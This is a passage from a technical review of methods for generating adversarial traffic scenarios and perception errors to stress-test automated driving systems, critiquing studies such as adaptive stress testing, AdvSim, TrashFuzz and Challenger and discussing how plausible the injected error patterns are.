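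In the first scenario, Turlej suggests that the drifting error made the other car seem to be changing lanes. Negative errors appear to point right, so the car would have seemed to be moving away from the merge lane and leaving room for the ego vehicle. But the policy's input, as he describes it, contains each vehicle's current state. Unless the network also uses earlier positions, it can't detect a drift, only that the car is off-centre and pointing straight ahead. A real tracker would probably also have turned the drift into a perceived sideways speed of about 1.8 m/s, which the search left out.

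Turlej's explanation of the third scenario is more convincing. The other car was moving left but appeared 1 m too far right, so its lane change looked less advanced than it was. At a sideways speed of 1 m/s, this error is equivalent to a one-second delay. The other car was much faster than the ego vehicle, and Turlej thinks even a slightly later lane change could have avoided the crash. He adds that delays or a badly calibrated filter in the perception system could cause similar errors.

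The cost term ranks these errors in a questionable order. If the first error drifts evenly from −1.5 m to +1 m over 1.4 s, it passes through zero after 0.84 s, and its cost is ½ × 1.5 × 0.84 + ½ × 1 × 0.56, or about 0.9 m·s. A steady offset of 1 m has a cost of 1.4 m·s over the same 1.4 s and 4 m·s over 4 s, so the search favors the drift in both cases. But a steady offset needs only one cause, such as a camera mounted at a slightly wrong angle, while the drift requires the error to move from one side of the car to the other in 1.4 s.

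Turlej's own sensor model would reverse this ranking if the sideways error followed the same Ornstein–Uhlenbeck process as his distance error. Holding a 1 m offset for 1.4 s would then require almost no random change, while the drift would require 14 random changes in the same direction, each about 1.4 times the typical size. By a rough calculation, the steady offset would be about a million times more likely than the drift. Using the negative log-probability from that model as the cost would fix the ranking without changing the rest of the search.

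It is also unclear whether the crashes would have happened without the perception errors. Turlej doesn't compare the joint search with a search over traffic alone or over errors alone, and he doesn't report replaying the scenarios with correct perception. Such a replay is especially important for the third scenario, because in Experiment 1 the same kind of policy failed to react to a partial cut-in that it perceived correctly, and it may have failed here for the same reason.

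The policy was also easy to make fail. It had trained with the true state, and such a policy failed in most motorway episodes with lasting perception errors, even in ordinary traffic. A more informative test would use the policy that trained with lasting errors.

### Errors that switch on and off

The joint search doesn't produce missed detections, ghost cars or lane-marking errors. Turlej assumes for this method that these errors don't significantly affect the policy, but admits that this is rarely true of real systems. He suggests running his sensor models inside the system under test, but didn't try it. The search would then have little control over the errors, because the sensor models produce them at random. At his rate of one dropout per 1,000 updates, a dropout of the other car would begin in only about 1.4% of simulations lasting 1.4 s. The search would have to simulate the same traffic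 many times to detect the effect of a dropout.

Alternatively, the search can choose the dropouts. It can represent each one with a start time t₀ and a duration D, and delete the car from the perceived state between t₀ and t₀ + D.

In the braking example, a half-second dropout causes a crash only if it starts in the last 0.1 s before the front car brakes. A 2 s dropout can cause one if it starts at any time in the last 1.6 s. If a search draws t₀ and the time of the braking at random from a nine-second drive, the short dropout has roughly a 1% chance of starting in its window and the long one about 18%.

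This suggests starting with long dropouts and shortening them later, as Sadeghi and colleagues do in fixed traffic. It also helps to measure t₀ from the moment the front car brakes instead of from the start of the drive. Otherwise, moving the braking by half a second would spoil a dropout that was already well timed.

A dropout needs a different penalty, because the perceived state contains no position to compare with the true one. The search should penalize each new gap as well as its length. Penalizing only duration would be simpler, but it would treat two half-second gaps like a single one-second gap. These have very different probabilities in the Markov chain from the earlier example, which loses a car with probability 0.1 per half-second frame and finds it again with probability 0.3. One gap of two frames has a probability of 0.1 × 0.7 × 0.3, or 2.1%, while two separate gaps of one frame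 each have a probability of at most (0.1 × 0.3)², or 0.09%.

The same encoding works for a lane marking that disappears. For a misplaced marking, the search could use one error spline for each coefficient of the cubic, and the sideways offset c₀ is the obvious one to start with. A ghost car needs a start time, a duration, a starting position and a speed. None of this is hard to program, but each addition enlarges the search. Two agents with six values per control need 24 numbers. Position errors with six values per coordinate add another 24, and one dropout per agent adds 4 more, for a total of 52.

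### Choosing pedestrians and sensor noise by their likelihood

Warner and colleagues used adaptive stress testing to search for perception errors alone, but its first applications to cars searched for traffic behavior and perception errors together. In *Adaptive Stress Testing for Autonomous Vehicles*, Koren, Alsaif and colleagues (2019) tested a car approaching a crosswalk at 25 mph (11 m/s). At each time step, the search chose each pedestrian's acceleration (two components) and the errors in the pedestrian's measured position and velocity (four components). A simple tracker smoothed the measurements and passed them to the driving software.

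The search tries to maximise a total reward with three parts:

- 0 for a crash
- −10,000 − 1,000 × (distance between car and pedestrian, in metres) if the time runs out without a crash
- −log(1 + M) for every other step

M is the Mahalanobis distance, which measures how far the six numbers are from their expected values in units of their normal variation. The expected values are all zero, so an ordinary pedestrian walks at a constant velocity and an ordinary measurement is exact. The large penalty makes the search find a crash first, and the small penalties then push it towards less unusual crashes.

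Koren and colleagues call M a proxy for probability, but it can rank perception errors in the wrong order. One step with M = 10 incurs a penalty of log 11, or 2.4, while ten steps with M = 1 incur 10 × log 2, or 6.9, so the single large error is penalized less. Under the Gaussian distribution they assume, the penalty should be M²/2, which gives 50 for the single error and 5 for the ten small ones, so the small errors are far more likely. The distribution also treats every step as independent, so a constant offset incurs a new penalty at each step even if a single fault causes all of it.

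The driving software is a version of the Intelligent Driver Model that treats the nearest pedestrian in the road as a vehicle ahead and ignores anyone who has not yet stepped into the road. Koren and colleagues compared two search methods: a tree search over sequences of random seeds and a neural network trained by reinforcement learning. A reward closer to zero means a less unusual crash.

| Pedestrians at the start | Tree search, reward | Tree search, sensor noise set to zero | Reinforcement learning, reward | Simulation steps, tree search / reinforcement learning |
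| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| One, 2 m from the middle of the car's lane | −131 | −71 | −62 | 491 million / 0.8 million |
| One, 4 m from the middle | −38 | −15 | −1.7 | 1.85 million / 0.8 million |
| Two, on opposite sides | −161 | −104 | −52 | 1,610 million / 1 million |

The best solutions used almost no sensor noise. The tree search did worse partly because it couldn't switch the noise off, and small errors at every step added up to a large penalty. The paper says reinforcement learning needed less than 1% of the simulation steps in all cases, but in the second scenario it needed 43%.

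The search could choose both traffic and perception errors, but it chose traffic. That correctly answered Koren and colleagues' question, since a car that ignores people at the kerb will hit some of them even with perfect sensors. But the result is weak evidence of how the car copes with bad measurements. When Warner and colleagues let the same method choose only the errors, the crashes it found involved very improbable error sequences.

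Koren and colleagues blame the pedestrian for the first and third crashes, because the pedestrian walked towards the car. They blame the car for the second crash, which shows that the car should look beyond the kerb. They propose counting only crashes for which the car is responsible. This would remove some uninformative results, but the second crash would still count, and it needed no perception error either.

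Later versions also let the search set both the pedestrians' accelerations and the sensor noise. *Adaptive Stress Testing with Reward Augmentation for Autonomous Vehicle Validation* (2019) draws accelerations between −1 and 1 but noise between 0 and 1. If the program adds these values directly, it can shift a pedestrian's perceived position in only one direction along each axis. In *The Adaptive Stress Testing Formulation* (2020), the crosswalk example has penalties for failing to find a crash that are ten times as large, so when the search can't find a likely crash, an unlikely one scores even better relative to none.

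### Excluding crashes that nobody could avoid

*Synthesis-guided Adversarial Scenario Generation for Gray-box Feedback Control Systems with Sensing Imperfections* (Yang and Ozay, 2021) makes it harder for the search to rely on traffic alone. The method needs a simple model of how the vehicles move, but it treats the driving policy as a black box. The search chooses a disturbance w, which includes the actions of other road users, and sensor noise v, both within fixed limits.

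First, the method calculates the set of states from which the disturbance can force a crash no matter how well the policy drives, even with perfect perception. A scenario may not start in this set. It then works backwards from the set:

1. It looks for an observation that is dangerous whatever the policy does. For every possible action, there must be a true state that could produce this observation, and a disturbance that would lead from that state into the set.
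2. It asks the policy what it would do with this observation.
3. It calculates all the true states that could produce the observation and from which the policy's actual answer could lead into the set. These states become the new target.
4. It repeats the process until the target includes a permitted starting state.

Following the chain forwards then gives the disturbance and the noise for every step. The search queries the policy only once per observation, and a neural network's complexity doesn't affect the geometric calculations.

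In the simplest example, a point moves down a plane by one unit per step towards an obstacle 14 units wide. The policy can move it left or right by up to 1.2 units per step. Sensor noise can shift its perceived sideways position by up to 1 unit, and the disturbance can push it by up to 0.2. One policy moves the point left if it appears left of the middle, and right otherwise. If the point is 0.5 to the right of the middle but appears 0.1 to the left, the policy moves it left by 1.2. It is then 0.7 to the left, but noise of 0.9 makes it appear on the right, so the policy moves it back. The point starts 14 to 17 steps above the obstacle and needs about seven steps to clear it against the disturbance. If the noise keeps the point near the middle for the first half of the approach, no policy can then prevent a collision.

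Yang and Ozay found that crashes in which sensor noise plays a key role usually occur near decision boundaries, where a small change in the observation reverses the action. A policy that has no memory and must pass an obstacle on one side or the other has to switch somewhere. Learned policies have the same problem. In one example, a neural network uses camera images to steer a car past a stationary lorry. The network learned from a planner that sometimes passed on the left and sometimes on the right, and its output changes sharply in the middle. The search made the car crash by shifting the camera's apparent position sideways by at most 17 cm. In the random simulation they show for comparison, the car avoided the lorry.

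Their intersection example shows most clearly why the traffic and the errors belong in one search. Two automated cars approach an intersection without communicating. Each knows its own position to within 25 cm and the other's to within 1 m, and the car that can cross sooner has priority. Dozens of simulations with random noise and disturbances produced no collision. The search found a collision in which both cars have the same position and speed, but each perceives itself as first, so both accelerate. If they had the same speed and one were more than 1.25 m ahead, the permitted position errors could not make each car perceive itself as first. The errors are dangerous only in a narrow range of traffic situations, and those situations would look harmless in a test with perfect perception if the cars can break a tie.

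The method also found a violation from a permitted starting state in 11 of 18 randomly generated problems. Yang and Ozay then ran ten simulations with random noise and disturbances from each of those 11 starting states, and only 4 of the 110 runs failed. In the obstacle example, S-TaLiRo, a general search tool, made only one of four policies fail, after about 18 minutes. The new method needed less than 25 seconds for each policy. Yang and Ozay acknowledge that the comparison is unfair, because S-TaLiRo doesn't use a model of the motion and so has a harder task.

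Yang and Ozay's condition on the starting state guarantees that some policy with perfect perception could have avoided the crash, but not that the tested policy would have. A policy that brakes too gently might crash from the same state even without sensor noise. They attribute one of their failures to a controller that didn't use its full permitted range, so weak control contributed to at least that one.

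The noise limits also don't reflect how likely the errors are. In the obstacle example, the sideways error has to jump repeatedly between left and right, and a tracker would smooth out much of this. The method also assumes that the policy has no memory, so it doesn't cover a policy that picks one side and stays with it, which would be much harder to trap at a decision boundary.

### One search or two stages

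The tester can also search in two stages, first for dangerous traffic with perfect perception, then for perception errors with that traffic fixed. With the numbers above, this replaces a single search over 52 values with one over 24 and another over 28. The second stage can use any of the error searches from the previous section unchanged.

In the braking example, two stages are enough. The first stage finds that hard braking reduces the gap from 15 m to 10 m, and the second finds a dropout that turns this into a crash. But the tester has to set the first stage to stop at a near miss. Otherwise, if the search can also move the front car closer, it will cause a crash without any perception error, and the second stage will have no safe drive to disrupt.

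Adversarial traffic alone may often be enough to make current learned systems crash. *Model-Aware Generation of Safety-Critical Scenes for Robust End-to-End Driving* (2026) examined collisions in simulated crash tests of DiffusionDrive, a neural network that drives from camera images. The network's own perception had detected the adversarial agent in 95.9% of these collisions, compared with 95.8% for SparseDrive, a similar system. The paper concludes that planning is the bottleneck.

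However, an agent counts as detected if the system finds it in at least half of the cases at distances of 5 to 35 m. A car that disappears for half a second just as it begins to brake would easily count as detected. Raising the requirement from 30% to 70% lowers DiffusionDrive's figure from 97.8% to 89.3%, so the conclusion doesn't depend much on the exact threshold. But no such threshold accounts for when the misses occur, and the figures don't show whether the reported position was accurate enough. Perception errors probably contributed to more than the remaining 4.1% of collisions.

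Searching for traffic first fails when the traffic that is most dangerous with perfect perception isn't the traffic in which errors do the most harm. At the intersection, for example, the first stage would select a car that ignores the other's priority rather than two cars that arrive together and cross in an orderly way, so the second stage would never test perception errors in the tie. More hazardous traffic can even make an error less harmful, as the slow car did for the camera-only vehicle that Piazzoni and colleagues tested.

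If the search for perception errors comes first, it runs in ordinary traffic, where a half-second dropout has almost no effect. This gives little basis for choosing one starting time over another, so the search would probably find long dropouts or large position errors that are harmful in any traffic.

Gu, Koufos and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems*, also choose traffic and perception errors together, but more coarsely. A large language model writes a scenario from a template, specifying the other vehicles and a condition such as fog, rain or night. Their system converts this condition into errors in lane offset, speed and position. It simulates each scenario with and without the errors and compares the results. A coordinating program then selects which scenarios to vary next.

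With this coordination, 52 of every 100 scenarios on a simulated highway produced a failure, compared with 14 without it. At a roundabout, coordination slightly reduced the number, from 58 to 52. Each figure comes from 50 rounds of testing, so the difference at the roundabout could be chance. The vehicle followed fixed rules rather than a learned policy. The failures include "perception faults", which are safety-relevant differences between the true and perceived states, and the program itself partly creates these differences. Collisions are a clearer measure, and on the highway the collision rate rose from 2% to 13% with coordination.

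Running each scenario with and without the perception error could show which crashes needed it, but Gu and colleagues report only combined rates. They also do not compare their method with a search in stages, and neither do Turlej, Koren and colleagues, or Yang and Ozay. There is therefore no direct evidence on which approach finds more failures for the same number of simulated drives.

A reasonable compromise is to search for traffic and errors together but accept a crash only if the policy avoids crashing in the same traffic when given the true state. This condition is stricter than Yang and Ozay's because it concerns the policy under test rather than the best possible one. It is easy to apply in Turlej's generator, where removing the errors doesn't change the other vehicles' controls. The second simulation is needed only when the first ends in a crash, so the check adds very little computation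 early in a search, when most drives are uneventful.

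## Letting perception errors arise from simulated sensor data

If a test generator changes the scene instead of the perceived state, it doesn't need a model of every type of perception error. It moves a vehicle or a roadside object, simulates what the sensors would record in the new scene, and runs the real perception software on the simulated data. If the software misses a pedestrian, the error fits both the scene and the detector.

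### Moving a vehicle and editing the lidar data

Earlier work had tested camera-based policies this way in one or two simulated scenes. Wang, Pun and colleagues (2021), in *AdvSim*, applied the idea to lidar-based driving systems and generated more than 4,000 scenarios from recorded traffic. Their generator, also called AdvSim, takes a six-second recording in which other vehicles come close to the ego vehicle's possible paths, and works as follows:

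1. It picks the vehicle closest to the ego vehicle and samples 200,000 random paths for it with a kinematic bicycle model. It deletes every path that leaves the road, hits another road user or hits the ego vehicle on its recorded path. The human driver's original manoeuvre is therefore a safe response to every path that remains.
2. It changes the vehicle's motion. The starting position can shift by up to 5 m and the starting speed by up to 5 m/s, and the acceleration and steering can change at every time step. AdvSim then replaces the result with the nearest allowed path.
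3. It edits the lidar data to match the new path.
4. It gives the driving system one second of edited data, and the system plans a path for the next five seconds.
5. It scores the plan. Collisions and large deviations from the human driver's path both raise the score.
6. A search algorithm uses the scores so far to choose the next change, and the process repeats from step 2.

The third step separates AdvSim from the traffic generators described earlier. Each lidar ray has a direction and a measured distance. AdvSim first deletes the points on the moved vehicle, which leaves a hole at the vehicle's old position and in the area behind it. It fills the hole using a 3D model of the background, then simulates the rays that would hit the vehicle in its new place. Where a ray now has two distances, AdvSim keeps the shorter one. For example, if a bus moves to 12 m away and a pedestrian stands 30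 m away in the same direction, the ray returns 12 m and the pedestrian disappears from the data. Everywhere else, the real lidar points stay unchanged.

Wang and colleagues search mainly with Bayesian optimisation, which fits a statistical model to the scores so far. The model predicts the score of each untried change and estimates how uncertain that prediction is. The next trial is a change that looks promising or whose score is uncertain. The search needed 75 trials per scene, which took under four minutes on a graphics processor. A genetic algorithm, which creates new changes from the best earlier ones, used 1,600 trials and caused fewer collisions.

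### What AdvSim found

Wang and colleagues tested four driving systems on 409 scenes. IL is an imitation-learning network that predicts the ego vehicle's future positions directly from lidar data and a map. NMP and P3 are end-to-end planners, which use one network to go from sensor data to a planned path but also produce intermediate outputs that people can read. PLT has separate detection, prediction and planning stages. The table shows the share of scenes in which the planned path led to a collision within five seconds, and a detection score for the systems that have one.

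| System | Collisions, original scenes | Collisions, AdvSim scenes | Detection score, original / AdvSim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IL | 20.4% | 25.2% | none |
| NMP | 14.5% | 42.2% | 81.7 / 72.7 |
| PLT | 12.1% | 31.6% | 83.5 / 75.2 |
| P3 | 8.5% | 32.0% | 64.9 / 63.2 |

The average collision rate rose from 13.9% to 32.8%. The paper describes this as an increase of over 200%, but it is about 136%. As with EMPERROR, the test is open-loop.

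It is unclear how many of the additional collisions came from perception errors. In one example, PLT's plan hits two pedestrians hidden from the lidar. A generator that passes the true state to the policy could not have found this failure. But P3's collision rate nearly quadrupled while its detection score barely changed. That score is an average over all vehicles, so it could miss a brief error at a critical moment, but many of P3's collisions probably came from bad forecasts or planning.

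The results have no baseline in which AdvSim edits the lidar data without making the traffic more dangerous, so some collisions could be due to flaws in the simulated points. The transfer results check this indirectly. On the scenes that AdvSim generated to attack IL, PLT's plans collided in 9.5% and P3's in 6.8%, both slightly below their rates on the original recordings. If edited lidar data caused collisions by itself, these rates should have gone up. The search may still have sometimes found a flaw that caused errors only in the system it was attacking.

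Retraining P3 on AdvSim scenes lowered its collision rate on such scenes from 32.0% to 17.7%. Retraining on difficult recorded scenes lowered it to 21.1%, so most of the benefit did not require simulated sensor data.

### Bins, benches and traffic lights

AdvSim rewards collisions and produces perception errors only incidentally. *Natural Adversaries* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2024) targets perception more directly with TrashFuzz, a generator that rearranges roadside bins, benches, trees and hydrants without changing other vehicles.

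TrashFuzz discards any change that breaks one of 12 rules for placing objects. Sun and colleagues took the rules from Singapore's official guidelines for streets and trees and from the instructions of three waste companies. For example, trees must stand at least 3 m from a lamp post, and bins must be at least 0.5 m apart with their handles facing away from the road. When the researchers placed objects at random, 56% of scenes with one object obeyed all the rules, but only 1.6% of scenes with seven did.

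TrashFuzz scores how close the ego vehicle came to breaking a traffic law. If the limit is 100 km/h and the vehicle reached at most 90, the score is 10. A score of zero or below is a violation. Many laws can be broken in several ways, so TrashFuzz splits 24 Chinese traffic laws and sub-laws into 82 possible violations and scores each one. In each round, it simulates a scene, then alters the objects one at a time and simulates each altered scene. The next round builds on the alteration that changed a score most relative to the size of the alteration.

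Sun and colleagues ran TrashFuzz on Apollo 7.0 in the LGSVL simulator. Apollo broke 15 of the 24 laws. LawBreaker, an earlier generator that changes the behaviour of vehicles and pedestrians, had made it break 14. Some violations may not have been due to the objects, because Apollo committed an average of 7 of the 82 possible violations with no objects added. The average rose to 13 with one object and to about 20 with seven.

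Apollo mistook bins for pedestrians, cyclists or vehicles, and sometimes merged two neighbouring bins into one vehicle. Usually it then hesitated or failed to move on. In other scenes, a few objects overloaded the software that reads traffic lights, which then reported red or yellow indefinitely, or green whatever the light showed. This is a good argument for simulating sensor data, since few people designing an error model would have thought to include traffic-light errors caused by bins.

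However, an overload depends on the computer as well as the scene. Sun and colleagues ran Apollo and the simulator on separate desktop machines, kept Apollo's average delay below 0.1 s and reproduced each problem at least three times, but they acknowledge that they can't fully rule out effects of the test environment. The bins are 3D models from an online store for game developers. Autoware, another open-source driving system, also mistook a bin for a pedestrian in a different simulator. Neither result shows what either system would do with a camera image of a real bin.

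### Policies without an object list

Injecting errors requires an object list that the policy uses, and many end-to-end policies don't have one. IL has no object list. NMP outputs detected objects but plans from the network's internal features, so deleting a car from its output wouldn't change the plan. P3 plans with a map of which areas are likely to be occupied. A tester could corrupt this map, but would need a different error model from the ones that delete and shift objects. For such policies, changing the sensor data is often the only practical way to cause a perception error.

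The tester also can't replay a crash with correct perception, because an end-to-end policy has no input for the true state.

*Challenger* (Xu, Li and colleagues, 2025) generates video for testing end-to-end driving policies that use cameras. It starts from a recorded nuScenes scene and makes one background vehicle adversarial. A diffusion model, trained on recorded driving to turn random noise into realistic paths, generates a batch of paths for that vehicle. A bicycle model simulates them, and a score rewards paths that come close to the ego vehicle and penalises leaving the road or hitting anything. Challenger then picks mostly high-scoring paths, adds some noise, uses the diffusion model to remove it, and scores the paths again, repeating this for five rounds. It discards the scene if the ego vehicle could no longer drive its recorded path safely. Finally, the neural network MagicDriveDiT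 renders the scene as video from six cameras.

The table shows how often the planned paths of four policies led to a collision, averaged over planning horizons of one, two and three seconds. The middle column is a control, for which MagicDriveDiT re-rendered the original scenes with the traffic unchanged.

| Policy | Real video | Same scenes, re-rendered | Challenger scenes |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
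| UniAD | 0.29% | 0.32% | 3.95% |
| VAD | 0.26% | 0.37% | 7.05% |
| SparseDrive | 0.11% | 0.16% | 1.03% |
| DiffusionDrive | 0.10% | 0.16% | 1.67% |

Challenger produced collision rates about 7 to 19 times those in the re-rendered scenes. In a smaller test with UniAD, the full method caused collisions in 6.17% of samples, compared with 0.80% without the search's scoring and repeated rounds.

Challenger does not search for perception errors, though. It renders only the final scene, and neither the images nor the policy's response to them affects which path it chooses. Xu and colleagues reviewed some of the failures of UniAD and SparseDrive and found two common types. In the first, the policy forecast the other vehicle's movement wrongly. For example, UniAD expected a car on its right to turn right when the car was overtaking. In the second, the policy planned unsafely despite a reasonable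 forecast. Missed detections were not among the common types, which fits the earlier finding that SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive had usually detected the vehicle they hit.

### Cost and control

Challenger renders only once because rendering is slow. One scene takes almost 14 minutes, including 6.6 minutes of rendering on four graphics processors. Rendering 75 candidates for each scene, as many as AdvSim tries, would take more than eight hours. AdvSim takes about three seconds per trial because it edits a small part of a recording and needs only one plan. Injection takes even less computation because the tester doesn't have to run any perception software.

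The search also has less control over the errors. A search that injects errors can place the dropout from the braking example just before the front car brakes. With simulated sensor data, the search has to find a scene in which the detector loses the car at that moment, perhaps because another vehicle briefly blocks the view, and the allowed changes may not produce such a scene. Most changes won't make the detector miss the car, so a score based only on crashes gives the search little guidance. A score based on the detector's confidence might help, but an end-to-end policy may not report this confidence.

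A tester could first use injection to find which errors are dangerous, then look for scenes in which the real detector makes them. This would only work for policies with an object list.

### Simulated and real sensor data compared

A perception error in simulation matters only if the real sensors would have led to a similar one. *A Multi-Modality Evaluation of the Reality Gap in Autonomous Driving Systems* (Lambertenghi, Flores Valdez and Stocco, 2025) compares simulation with reality using a small model car on an indoor track. One driving system used a depth sensor, grouped nearby points into obstacles, and planned a path around them. The other was an end-to-end network that learned to steer from real camera images. The researchers ran each system on the real track and in a simulated copy. They also tried two mixtures, one in which a real car received fully simulated sensor data and one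 in which virtual obstacles were added to a real car's sensor data. The table shows how many runs ended with the car leaving the track or hitting something.

| System and track | Real | Simulated | Real car, simulated sensor data | Real car, virtual obstacles in real data |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Depth sensor, difficult layout | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 2 of 8 | 4 of 8 |
| End-to-end, difficult layout | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 5 of 5 | 0 of 5 |
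| End-to-end, unfamiliar room | 3 of 3 | 0 of 3 | not tested | 3 of 3 |

In the first row, simulation missed failures that occurred on the real track. When the planner received the true obstacle positions, all eight runs succeeded both on the track and in simulation, so the real failures came from perception, and the simulated depth data had been too clean to cause them. In the second row, simulation introduced a problem that did not exist in reality. The network had learned from real images, and the simulated ones were probably too different from them. The problem remained when the system drove a real car, but went away when it received mostly real sensor data.

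The numbers are small. If the real and simulated runs in the first row had the same failure rate, all four failures would still fall among the real runs about 4% of the time. Results from a toy car avoiding obstacles indoors are also weak evidence of how often a full-size detector would be wrong. But the experiment shows that the same simulator can be too easy for one system and too hard for another, so a tester can't correct simulated failure rates by assuming they are always too high or always too low.

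The results also support editing real recordings rather than simulating everything. AdvSim keeps most of the real lidar data, much like the arrangement that matched the real track. TrashFuzz uses entirely synthetic scenes. Challenger redraws every image, and in its control, re-rendering alone raised the collision rates of VAD, SparseDrive and DiffusionDrive by roughly 40% to 65%. Xu and colleagues call the differences minimal, and they are small in absolute terms. For DiffusionDrive's three-second plans, collisions rose from about 10 to 24 in 6,019 samples. But a search for failures in re-rendered video could end up selecting the very collisions that re-rendering causes.

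*The Reality Gap in Automated Driving Systems Testing* (Lambertenghi, Weissl and colleagues, 2026) calls the two problems false confidence and false alarms. It reviews 235 studies of the gap between simulation and reality, 105 of them about perception. Only 61 of the 235 reported more than one kind of measurement, such as both how closely the sensor data matched and whether the vehicle behaved the same way. Most studies therefore can't show whether more realistic sensor data makes a test result more reliable. Engineers interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat* (2026), a study of several companies, said that a simulator good enough for testing planning may still be unsuitable for testing perception.

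Before a search, a tester can at least run the perception software on each recorded scene and its re-rendered copy, and drop the scenes where the results differ noticeably. This check doesn't cover the part of the scene that the search changes, because no real recording of that part exists.

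## Judging whether an error pattern is plausible

Real perception software running on simulated sensor data produces its own errors, but a search that injects errors can create any pattern its encoding allows. The tester therefore needs a way to reject patterns that no perception system would produce. The table lists six criteria and shows how each can wrongly accept an implausible pattern or wrongly reject a plausible one.

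| Criterion | What the tester needs | Implausible pattern it accepts | Plausible pattern it rejects |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Small total error | true and perceived states, and a weight for each variable | a car jumps 10 m sideways for one report of 0.1 s (1 m·s) | a badly aligned camera places a car 1 m off for 10 s (10 m·s) |
| High perception-quality score | a score, and the range of scores the real detector achieves | every car is exactly in place for the whole drive, apart from one short gap | the detector misses most distant cars in heavy rain |
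| High likelihood under a fitted PEM | recordings with known true states, and a model fitted to them | hundreds of reports in a row have no position error at all | a car is missing for two seconds, if the model treats reports as independent |
| Bound on latent variables | a generative PEM | every latent value is at its limit at the same time | an ordinary random draw has one value just over the limit |
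| Known physical cause | a description of sight lines, light, weather and road surface | a lamp post hides a car for 0.1 s, and the car stays missing for 10 s | the detector misses a car in plain view because of its unusual paintwork |
| Match with logged errors | long recordings of the system itself, with an independent reference | a gap recorded behind a lorry is copied to an empty road | a real error is too rare to appear in the recordings |

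### What the criteria measure

Total error uses no data from a detector, so it can't be used to tell which errors a detector tends to make. This is why the merging search described earlier favoured a quick drift over a steady offset. Total error works better for comparing errors of the same type, because the smaller of two steady offsets is usually more likely.

Sadeghi and colleagues refined their crash patterns for NDS-t, a perception-quality score that measures average accuracy over a drive. Most of the refined patterns scored higher than every nuScenes validation recording that BEVFusion processed. This is evidence that those patterns are implausible, because a detector that never scored that high on the recordings is unlikely to do so on the one drive that ends in a crash.

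The scores are so high because the search starts from the true state and changes only parts of it, leaving every other detection exact. A tester could add ordinary random errors to those detections and check whether the policy still crashes. Some of the patterns would probably stop causing crashes, since small random disturbances often made them harmless.

Likelihood under a fitted PEM measures how well an error pattern matches a detector's recorded behaviour, as far as the model captures that behaviour. Sadeghi and colleagues report that their crash patterns rank between the 95th and 99th percentiles of likelihood, compared with real detector output. But exact positions also inflate these percentiles. Small position errors are more common than large ones, so a bell-shaped error distribution peaks at zero, and a pattern with no errors gets the highest likelihood.

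The researchers also searched for the crash pattern with the highest likelihood. In the scenario of following a car at constant speed, this pattern had 145 missed detections and 358 detections with an average position error that rounds to zero. The 358 detections give 716 coordinate errors. If these errors were Gaussian and independent, dividing each by its standard deviation and summing the squares should give about 716, give or take 38. In this pattern the sum is presumably close to zero, which no real detector would achieve. A better test would reject patterns whose likelihood is either unusually high or unusually low.

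Sadeghi and colleagues suspect that their likelihood doesn't penalise some missed detections. This may be because the model scores a missed car by the probability of a miss, but a detected car by the probability of detection times the density of the position error, which is a probability per square metre. Suppose a distant car has a 30% chance of being missed, and its position errors have a standard deviation of 1 m in each direction. The density at zero error is 1/(2π), or 0.16, so even a detection with no position error contributes only 0.7 × 0.16 = 0.11, while a miss contributes 0.3. A search for high likelihood would therefore delete this car. Measuring in centimetres would make the density 10,000 times smaller and favour deletion even more, although the detector would be the same.

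Bounding the latent variables limits how far an error pattern can move from the PEM's most likely output. The bound that Hanselmann and colleagues use allows all of an object's values to be extreme at once, yet it would exclude nearly every random draw for a whole scene. A scene with 20 real objects and the 128 slots for ghosts has 4,736 latent values, and the probability that all of them stay within three standard deviations is about 3 in a million. Limiting the combined size of each object's 32 values would more closely match what the model produces.

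Under the physical-cause criterion, an error is plausible if something in the scene explains it. Piazzoni and colleagues list several influences: where an object is relative to the sensors, its size and material, how much of it other objects hide, and what the system perceived a moment earlier. For example, lidar works less well on dark surfaces. But *Injecting Hallucinations in Autonomous Vehicles* also traces missed detections to poor generalisation by the neural network and to synchronisation errors between components, causes that a tester would miss by looking only at the scene.

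A cause should also explain how long the error lasts. *On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* (2026) describes two tests with a real car, at 10 and 25 mph, in which a person partly blocked the view. Detection was late or unstable, as in some of the paper's simulations. The paper concludes that its simulations accurately reflect real perception, though two tests are limited evidence for that. The tests support partial occlusion as a cause of delayed detection, but they can't show how long such delays usually last.

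The most direct test of plausibility is whether the system's logs contain a similar error. Testers must decide what counts as similar, because no pattern will match a recording exactly. A detection gap as long as a logged one can still be implausible in a different scene, so testers should compare the distance, visibility and weather as well as the error itself.

I would give most weight to logged errors where there are enough of them, and use physical causes to judge errors that are missing because the log is too short. A quality score or total error can then help choose between otherwise similar patterns.

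### Misses that follow one another

Suppose a perception system sends 10 reports a second and misses the car in front in 5% of them. If the misses are independent, the probability that all five reports in a given half second are misses is 0.05⁵, or about 3 in 10 million. If a miss is followed by another miss 80% of the time, the probability is 0.05 × 0.8⁴, or about 2%. That is 65,536 times as high, although the overall miss rate is the same.

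With persistent misses, a new gap begins in 1% of reports, and 41% of gaps last at least five reports. The policy would encounter a new gap of half a second or more about every 24 seconds of driving, compared with about every 94 hours with independent misses.

Gaps of this length can cause collisions. In the motorway tests of *Failure Analysis of Safety Controllers in Autonomous Vehicles Under Object-Based LiDAR Attacks* (2025), making the front car disappear for more than 0.4 s led to collisions in 27.3% of runs. The controller treated the car as a new object when it reappeared, and braking began 0.6 s late on average. In stop-and-go traffic, collisions were less common, but the vehicles came within 1 m of each other in 34.6% of runs, compared with 2.3% under normal perception.

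Longer gaps make the assumption of independence even more misleading. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a vehicle approaching a stopped car. The vehicle's tracker drops the car after nine consecutive misses, and five more misses lead to a crash. At the rates above, the probability of 14 misses in a row is about 6 × 10⁻¹⁹ if they are independent and about 1 in 360 if they persist, so a tester who assumed independence would dismiss the crash as impossible.

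Persistent misses also tend to affect particular places. *Empowering Microscopic Traffic Simulators with Realistic Perception using Surrogate Sensor Models* (2025) compares random dropouts with a model that imitates lidar detection. Automated vehicles detect about the same number of other vehicles on average under both. But in the lidar model, a vehicle following a lorry or bus cannot detect the traffic beyond it for as long as the view is blocked. This led a program that used the detections to control traffic lights to underestimate traffic delays. Random dropouts caused smaller errors, because a vehicle missing from one report often reappeared in the next.

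### When traffic and errors share a cause

Multiplying the overall probabilities of the traffic and the errors is correct only if the two are independent. They often aren't, because the same weather or road layout can affect both.

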